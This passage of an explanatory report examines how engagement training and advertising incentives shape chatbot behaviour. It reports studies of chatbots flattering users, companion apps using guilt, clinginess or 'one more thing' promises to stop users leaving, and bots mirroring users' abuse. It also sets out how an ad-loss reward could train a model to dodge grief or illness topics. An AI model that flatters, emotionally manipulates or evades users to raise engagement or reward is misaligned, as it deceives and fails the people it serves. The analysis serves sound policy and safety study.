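These comparisons used simulated users, and a separate model predicted whether they would return. Simulated results had matched the direction of change in earlier live tests in 86% of the cases where both showed a clear effect. Slingshot then gave real users a version trained on a balanced reward, which improved retention. In simulations of several trained versions, agreement with users fell even as predicted return visits rose. Flattery therefore seems to be an easy way to bring people back, but not the only way.

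### Guilt and delayed goodbyes

Companion apps also use emotional pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. These five apps averaged 37%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, so the ad-funded apps had both the highest and the lowest rates of the five. The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote but not how companies trained them, so it cannot show that engagement training caused the manipulation.

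The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They then received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100.

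| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Promise of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

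All five tactics made people stay longer, but a polite appeal to curiosity was the most effective. It did not make the conversation more enjoyable, and readers did not say they were more likely to leave the app.

Anger partly explained why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies. This is the clearest evidence that provocation can increase engagement in private chats. But anger did not explain the extra time they spent chatting, which suggests that people sent a quick objection and left. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to go. The harshest tactics also made people much more likely to say they would abandon the app.

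The average gain is small because most conversations do not end with a goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If the strongest tactic added 82 seconds to each conversation with a goodbye, it would add about 9 to 19 seconds to the average conversation.

An extra minute is also not emotional dependence. De Freitas and colleagues measured a single goodbye, so their work cannot show whether repeated appeals would make people lonelier or more attached to a chatbot over several months.

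### Tests of rude and provocative chatbots

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a rude or polite version of the same assistant and counted how often they returned. The closest tests give mixed results. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine making a choice, such as ordering a burger, then showed them a chatbot's attempt to change their mind.

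In one experiment, a blunt chatbot that told people what they "should not" do provoked more resistance and was less persuasive than a polite one. But participants found the polite chatbot unsurprising and unengaging. A third chatbot, which let slip its disapproval and then corrected itself, also provoked some resistance, but people found it more surprising, funny and engaging. A chatbot that sometimes shows disapproval may therefore be more entertaining than one that is always polite. However, the experiment measured people's impressions of brief exchanges, and none of the chatbots was abusive.

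The study with three chatbots supports the same conclusion. At least a fifth of participants chose something other than the neutral or sycophantic chatbot when the challenging one came last, and about a quarter did when it came second. Some people evidently want a chatbot that disagrees with them, but a chatbot can disagree without being rude.

Some people also seek out abuse as entertainment. *Antagonistic AI* (2024) gives examples of chatbots that belittle users on purpose, including a game in which the user agrees to accept every insult. According to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Character.ai offers characters with names such as "Alice the Bully" and "Toxic Girlfriend". These characters may be a small part of the service. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) concluded that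 most of the site appeared to be fairly harmless fan fiction, although it covered only public characters, not private chats.

When companion chatbots become abusive, they are often following the user's lead. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), chatbots' levels of harassment, sexual content and hate did not differ significantly from their users' levels. The chatbots went along with about 45% of users' sudden increases in harassment and 60% to 70% of their sudden increases in sexual or violent language. Training that rewards agreement could strengthen this tendency, making a chatbot hateful to hateful users while it stays pleasant to everyone else.

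Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 are weak evidence that engagement training produces hate, because the pressure to keep replies engaging came from written instructions, not from a reward used in training. Grok also posted in a public feed, so the episode is better evidence about chatbots that write for an audience than about private assistants.

### What a brand-safety filter would notice

Some results of engagement training would be easier for a brand-safety classifier to detect than others. The last column below is a judgement based on published ad rules, because no one appears to have run such a classifier on these experiments' outputs.

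| Result | Evidence that engagement training causes it in private chats | Would a filter flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate | Weak; abuse often follows the user's own language | Usually |
| Sensational falsehoods | Weak; the main evidence concerns posts for simulated audiences | Sometimes, if the filter can check facts |
| Flattery | Strong; user approval made Meta AI more effusive and probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy | Rarely |
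| Emotional dependence | Limited; guilt and curiosity delay goodbyes, but long-term effects are unclear | Only if the rules cover it and the signs are obvious |

Falsehoods are hard to catch when they sound ordinary. A filter could flag a familiar conspiracy theory, but it would need the original article to detect that a death toll had changed from 78 to 80, and access to the booking system to detect that a chatbot had lied about a reservation.

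Brand-safety filters would usually allow pleasant flattery, but they might flag the insult if a sycophantic chatbot agreed with an angry user that a colleague was worthless. They should also flag a therapy chatbot that encouraged a user to steal, because the conversation would be about crime. In both cases, the filter would react to the subject or the language, so the same chatbot could flatter other users without losing an ad.

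The models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored about the same on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy as they had before training, even though they gave some users dangerous advice. When only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour, the scores did not change at all. A verifier that tested ChatGPT with 1,000 conversations from typical, confident users could miss this kind of problem completely.

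Signs of emotional dependence, which OpenAI's ad rules cover, may appear only after months of use. A single plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" contains no profanity or hate, but users might still embarrass the company by sharing it. One participant in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues posted a screenshot on Reddit, where people called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

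A filter would also do least about the most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing". That promise kept people for longer without putting them off, and it contains nothing that a brand-safety classifier would flag. The reply most likely to count as threatening is the one in which the chatbot role-plays grabbing the user, and it already gave users a strong reason to abandon the app.

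## When lost ads would outweigh added engagement

A company that sells ads in its chatbot has a financial reason to prevent provocative answers only if those answers cost it more than it earns from the extra use they attract. Economists have modelled a similar choice for social media companies, which decide how much unpleasant content to remove or promote. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about who dislikes the content.

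### Moderating to attract readers

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, modelled a platform whose users both write posts and read them. Each user has a level of extremeness, x, between 0 and 1, and writes posts at that level. More extreme users enjoy posting more, which gives them a benefit of αx. Everyone gains v from reading, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than their own. If the platform deletes all posts above a threshold y, the total benefit for a user below it is:

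αx + v − (y² − x²) ÷ 2

People stay away if this total is negative. An ad-funded platform in the model earns the same amount from each user, so it chooses the threshold that attracts the most people. It deletes posts only if α is less than √(2v), that is, only if people care enough about reading compared with posting.

Suppose v is 0.32 and α is 0.2. Without moderation, the mildest 43% of people stay away and the other 57% join. If the platform deletes everything above 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth but attracts everyone else, so 80% join. If α were 1, 83% would join without moderation, and the platform would delete nothing.

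A subscription-funded platform moderates in fewer cases but is stricter when it does. In the example with α at 0.2, it would delete everything above about 0.46 and charge for the milder service. Liu and colleagues also examined 103 real platforms. Only two did not moderate, both funded mainly by subscriptions, and ad-funded platforms tended to have looser policies than subscription-funded platforms. This fits the model but doesn't show that the source of revenue caused the difference.

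The ad-funded platform in this model moderates to please readers, not advertisers. Liu and colleagues found that their results still hold if ad prices fall as content becomes more extreme, but only if the fall is small. The model also depends on people reading one another's posts. No one else reads a private ChatGPT conversation, so replacing an insult with a more polite answer cannot attract other readers. The model is more relevant to Grok's public replies on X.

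### Advertisers who dislike what users enjoy

*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, by Madio and Quinn, adds advertisers who fear for their reputations. The platform sets its ad price and the share of unsafe content it removes. Users gain φ from unsafe content (a loss if φ is negative), and each ad annoys them slightly. Advertisers earn r for each unit of audience and lose λ if the platform removes nothing. This loss is the same however many people use the platform, so it resembles the damage from a public scandal.

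Removing unsafe content makes advertisers more willing to buy, but it may also shrink the audience they are paying to reach. In the simplest version of the model, the platform removes nothing if:

λ ≤ r × φ

The right-hand side is the value to advertisers of the audience that unsafe content attracts. If users dislike unsafe content, φ is negative, so the condition cannot hold and the platform always removes some. If they enjoy it, the platform removes any only once advertisers' losses are large enough.

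When moderation is expensive, the platform removes more content as advertisers' aversion (λ) rises, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it removes less and cuts its ad price instead. With the values Madio and Quinn use to illustrate expensive moderation, the share removed peaks at about 13%. They also find that fiercer competition for users tends to make moderation looser.

In the model, the platform has another reason to leave unsafe content up, because a safer platform attracts more ads, which annoy users. This effect may be small in practice. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, cutting the ads in people's feeds by 82% increased the time they spent on Facebook by only 6% (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*).

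### Harmful content that holds attention

People can also spend more time on content that makes them worse off. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue that an ad-funded platform can profit from such content because it sells its users' time to advertisers. On a subscription platform, harmful content reduces what people will pay for the service.

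In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues model an ad-funded platform's profit with a price per ad that depends on the share of harmful content. Advertisers who dislike the content could therefore cancel out the gain from extra use. The appendix also shows when subscriptions would stop discouraging harmful content. If people value a platform more when others use it more, harmful content can make a subscription more attractive by increasing total activity. This requires a large user base that is not very sensitive to price. It is less likely for a private assistant, because one person's arguments with ChatGPT add little to its value for other users.

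Users may not foresee the harm. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a smaller rival, where some users foresee the harm when choosing between them and others don't. The dominant platform shows as much harmful content as it can unless enough users foresee the harm, in which case it earns more by showing less and keeping those users.

This difference probably matters for chatbots, because a user notices an insult immediately and can switch to another assistant, but may not realise that months of flattery have distorted a decision. Competition for users could therefore discourage insults even without advertisers, but do little to discourage flattery.

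### A break-even rule for an assistant

A simple calculation combines the main effects on an assistant's ad revenue. Suppose provocative answers increase the number of conversations by a share g. They also make a share c of the conversations that could carry ads unsuitable for them, and reduce the price of every remaining ad by a share d. Ad revenue rises if:

(1 + g) × (1 − c) × (1 − d) > 1

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not estimates for any real assistant.

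| Case | Extra conversations (g) | Conversations that lose ads (c) | Fall in ad prices (d) | Change in ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few conversations lose ads | 5% | 2% | 0% | +2.9% |
| More conversations lose ads | 5% | 8% | 0% | −3.4% |
| Few lose ads, but prices fall | 5% | 2% | 10% | −7.4% |

If use rises by 5% and ad prices stay the same, provocation no longer raises ad revenue once more than 4.8% of eligible conversations lose their ads. If 2% lose their ads, a 2.8% fall in prices cancels the remaining gain. A price fall affects every ad, including those in inoffensive conversations. Advertisers would therefore put more pressure on OpenAI by losing confidence in ChatGPT as a whole than by avoiding individual conversations.

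### Estimating the three inputs

The best evidence on g comes from social media, which may be a poor guide to private chats. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 9%, which implies that the posts had increased it by about 10%. An insult from a chatbot could instead drive its user away, making g negative. Ad revenue would then fall even if advertisers did not care about the toxicity.

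A polite answer might also be just as engaging as a toxic one. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) used a statistical model to estimate how rephrasing toxic tweets would change engagement, and predicted slightly more likes and retweets for the rephrased versions. Twitter may have made toxic tweets less visible, which could explain part of the difference. But if the result applies to chatbots, a company could remove the abuse from an answer, keep its substance and lose no engagement.

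Counting every abusive answer can overestimate c, because some of those conversations were already unsuitable for ads. Suppose 50 of every 100 conversations can carry ads, and the chatbot becomes abusive in eight of the 100. If the user's words had already made six of those eight unsuitable, only two of the 50 eligible conversations would lose an ad. That makes c 4%, so ad revenue would still rise by 0.8% if there were 5% more conversations.

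The rule also assumes that every eligible conversation is worth the same. The Information reported that ChatGPT has unused ad space, so some extra conversations may carry no ads. If OpenAI withholds a vacuum ad from a hostile conversation, the advertiser may spend the money on an ad in another conversation. If extra and excluded conversations were both worth half the average, the 2.9% gain in the first case would shrink to about 1.5%.

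Falling ad prices are not clear evidence of a penalty for toxicity. OpenAI cut its ad prices in 2026 while trying to attract advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. To estimate d, researchers would need to separate such discounts from price falls that followed a toxic incident. Prices might also barely change if a few brands left, because an exit lowers an ad's price only if the remaining bidders offer less.

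### The cost of writing answers

Another view of an uploaded video costs YouTube little, but an AI assistant uses computing power to generate each answer. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports an estimate that OpenAI's computing cost more than $9 billion in 2025. That total probably includes research and training, so it does not give the cost of an answer.

For a company that runs an assistant, the change in profit is roughly:

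ad revenue × [(1 + g)(1 − c)(1 − d) − 1] − cost of answers × g + change in subscription income

Suppose an assistant earns $100 from ads and spends $60 on answers for the users who see those ads. In the first case above, ad revenue rises by $2.90, but 5% more answers cost another $3, so profit falls by 10 cents. With the same inputs, provocation would raise profit only if answers cost less than about $58 for every $100 of ad revenue.

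Computing costs therefore discourage some engagement that advertisers would not object to. A chatbot's maker may lose money on someone who spends an hour receiving compliments from it, especially if advertisers pay only for clicks. A long argument about politics is worse for OpenAI financially, because its rules keep ads out of the conversation while it still pays for the computing.

This restraint may not last, because cheaper computing would make long conversations less expensive and a company may accept losses while it competes for users. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent or revenue at the expense of people's experience, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT*. That promise covers more than toxicity, but outsiders could not check it without knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

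### Income that does not depend on advertisers

Ads still provide a small part of OpenAI's total revenue, which the company has projected at about $35 billion for 2026. Annualised ad revenue rose from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It is unclear whether the higher rate will last.

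ChatGPT's ads launched in February and were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in August. If the rate rose steadily and stays at or below $3 billion a year in December, ads will bring in less than about $1.4 billion in 2026, or 4% of the projected total of $35 billion. Dividing $3 billion by $35 billion would give almost 9%, but that compares a seasonal peak with a full year.

OpenAI could therefore survive a substantial advertising penalty. At the pre-holiday rate of ad revenue, a 10% fall in all ad prices would cost it $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of projected 2026 revenue. As ad revenue grows, the same percentage fall would cost more.

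Most ChatGPT users do not subscribe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures of more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in only about $2 for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. A hypothetical $10 monthly subscription would bring in $120 a year, as much as the ads shown to 60 average users.

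Subscriptions can therefore fund content that advertisers reject. If a company offered an adult or companion mode on an ad-free plan, there would be no ads in those conversations for advertisers to withdraw. X moved in this direction when it limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers.

Madio and Quinn cite a study which found that some YouTube creators similarly shifted their efforts towards Patreon after YouTube tightened moderation in response to advertisers. Brand-safety pressure may therefore move some content to a paid service instead of eliminating it.

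A paid mode could still damage the ad business if it caused a public scandal. Suppose an adult mode added $100 million a year to profit at a company with $2 billion in annual ad revenue. A 5% fall in ad prices across the free service would cancel the gain. Advertisers could therefore influence what the company allows in a mode that carries no ads, but only if they blamed the whole company for that mode.

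Under a flat-fee subscription, someone who chats all night pays no more than someone who asks one question a day, but costs more to serve. The company wants both to renew, so it has a reason to make them satisfied or attached, but less reason to prolong each conversation.

Companies are unlikely to rely on subscriptions alone. In simulations based on their Facebook experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that ads were about as profitable as a subscription service. When users could choose between the two, about 17% paid to avoid ads, and total profits hardly changed. ChatGPT differs from Facebook, but the result suggests that it could sustain both a free version with ads and a paid version without them.

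### How the penalty differs from YouTube's

Creators who lose money on YouTube are in a different position from a company that runs an assistant. The creators studied by Bertaglia and colleagues decide what to make next and how to earn from it. ChatGPT has no independent creator making those decisions.

| | YouTube | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the content | A creator | OpenAI's model, in response to a user |
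| Who loses ad revenue | The creator and YouTube | OpenAI |
| Who usually sees the content | Anyone who finds the video | One user |
| What one exclusion affects | Every later view of the video | One conversation |
| How the producer can respond | Change the next video or find other income | Retrain the model or change its instructions |
| Whether the producer learns of the loss | A notice shows which video is affected | OpenAI has published no link from lost ads to training |

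When YouTube demonetises a video, the creator loses the ads on every later view for as long as the decision stands, which could be a million views. If ChatGPT insults someone, OpenAI may lose a single ad, and it would notice the loss only if the model repeated the behaviour in many conversations.

The same user can also make up for the lost ad later. Suppose OpenAI loses one ad because a conversation about football is provocative, but the user enjoys it and returns twice to ask about running shoes. If both later conversations show an ad, OpenAI gains one overall. A YouTube creator can also benefit if viewers of a demonetised video go on to watch the creator's other videos. But those may cover similar subjects and carry the same restrictions, whereas someone using an assistant can move from an argument to a shopping question in a minute.

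If the insult drives the user away, OpenAI also loses the ads it would have shown in that user's later shopping conversations, which could be worth far more than the one ad that brand-safety rules removed. The risk of losing users may therefore give OpenAI a stronger reason to prevent unprovoked abuse than brand-safety rules do.

### Why having one owner may help

OpenAI bears the whole loss when it withholds an ad because of its model's answer, whereas YouTube shares lost ad revenue with the video's creator. If a video loses $1,000 in ad revenue at the standard split, the creator loses $550 and YouTube loses $450.

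OpenAI can also fix the problem more directly than YouTube can, by retraining one model to change the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. YouTube has to persuade many separate creators to change, and some will move to Patreon or another video site. OpenAI would have a reason to act if toxic answers became common enough to threaten its ad business.

### Why withholding ads may be enough for the company

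Removing the ad is often the easiest way to protect advertisers. The user still reads the toxic answer, but no brand appears beside it. Madio and Quinn's model does not include this option, since its platform protects advertisers by removing unsafe content.

Their condition still helps show how a better ad filter can weaken the pressure to improve the content. Suppose r is 0.9 and φ is 0.05, so the platform tolerates unsafe content as long as λ is no more than 0.045. If λ is 0.1, the platform removes some of the content. If a filter then keeps enough ads away from unsafe content to cut λ by two-thirds, to 0.033, the platform has no reason to remove anything.

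The remaining penalty may also be too small to notice. If a new version of ChatGPT lost ads in an extra 0.1% of eligible conversations, OpenAI would lose about $2 million a year at the pre-holiday revenue rate. The Cyber Monday increase was 500 times as large. OpenAI could isolate the loss by giving randomly chosen users different versions, but it would have to look for the effect, and retraining might cost more than the lost ads.

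Having one owner therefore matters most when toxic answers are frequent or become public. Rare abuse in private costs so little ad revenue that a company focused only on ads could reasonably ignore it. OpenAI has other reasons to prevent it, including its own rules, legal risk and the possibility that users will leave.

### How lost ads could influence training

OpenAI could connect lost ads to training by recording which conversations its placement check rejects, working out whether the user or ChatGPT caused each rejection, and using the results to test or train the model.

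OpenAI could help separate the two causes by running the placement check twice, once on the user's messages alone and once with ChatGPT's answer included. If a polite question about religion had a 1% chance of rejection and an answer containing a slur raised that to 95%, the answer would be responsible for the increase. A civil refusal would not raise the chance of rejection if the user's hateful request had already put it at 95%.

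OpenAI could use the results to detect an increase in abuse before launching a new model, without training the model to attract ads. For example, it could give the old and new versions the same 100,000 polite questions. If the check rejected 20 of the old version's answers and 200 of the new one's, staff could delay the launch and investigate.

A stronger link would make lost ads part of the reward:

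reward = helpfulness − k × chance that the conversation loses its ad

Here k sets the size of the penalty. Reinforcement learning would then make the model less likely to produce answers that prevent ads from appearing. Every lost ad would affect training, even if no executive noticed the cost.

Such a reward would conflict with OpenAI's principle of answer independence because advertisers' general preferences would shape what the model wrote, even if it favoured no particular advertiser. The system proposed by Xu and colleagues avoids this by writing the answer before adding ads between its paragraphs. They consider it an advantage that engineers can improve the two parts separately.

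OpenAI could reduce toxicity without advertising data by scoring answers directly for insults and hate and penalising both in training. Lost ads would then give the company a financial reason to do this, but they would not be part of the reward. This seems safer because the model would learn to avoid abuse, not everything that advertisers dislike.

An outside check would need to cover what OpenAI rewards as well as where its ads appear. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), by one of the researchers behind the browser-extension experiment, suggests that regulators monitor which measures recommendation algorithms optimise. The same approach could show whether developers reward a chatbot for higher message counts or penalise it for lost ads.

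### The cost of avoiding sensitive subjects

OpenAI's ad rules also keep ads out of civil conversations about grief, illness and politics, so a model penalised for every lost ad could increase its reward by steering people away from these subjects.

Suppose a user asks for help after a parent's death. A thoughtful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but has an 80% chance of losing the conversation's ad. An evasive answer that soon turns to memorial gifts scores 0.6 and has a 30% chance of losing the ad. If k is 1, the thoughtful answer earns a reward of 0.1 and the evasive one earns 0.3. The model would learn to be evasive whenever k exceeded 0.6.

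OpenAI could prevent this by running the placement check on the user's question alone, then again with the answer included, and penalising only increases in the chance of rejection. The thoughtful answer would then receive no penalty, because the question would already have ruled out most ads. The model should also receive no bonus for making a sad conversation more suitable for advertising, or it would still learn to change the subject.

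Classifier mistakes could create similar problems. If the classifier confused a discussion of racism with racist abuse, the model might learn to avoid such discussions. Liu and colleagues show that a platform with imperfect moderation technology may even profit from removing moderate content more than extreme content. They also find that an ad-funded platform does not always benefit from better technology, so it may have little reason to correct such errors.

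In Madio and Quinn's model, a platform can remove more content than would be best for users, advertisers and the platform together. This can happen when users benefit from content that greatly worries advertisers. Conversations about illness and grief fit this description, because people may value them highly even though brands want to avoid them.

Computing costs add to the pressure even if lost ads play no part in training. A long conversation with a grieving user costs OpenAI money and should bring in no ad revenue. The company could save money by shortening its answers in such conversations or using a cheaper model for them. Subscriptions help cover these costs on paid plans, so people who cannot afford one would be more exposed to this kind of neglect.

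Evasive answers would also hurt OpenAI, because someone who gets a poor answer about an illness may switch to another assistant and take later shopping questions there. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep answering questions that carry no ads. That reason is weaker if users cannot tell that an answer left out something important, as is common with medical and legal questions.

If OpenAI did use ad exclusions in training, it could limit the penalty to hate, harassment and profanity in ChatGPT's own words. It could then ask doctors or other specialists whether the new model's answers about health, politics and grief were less useful than the old model's. Fewer abusive answers would not justify the change if the model had also stopped helping people with subjects that advertisers avoid.
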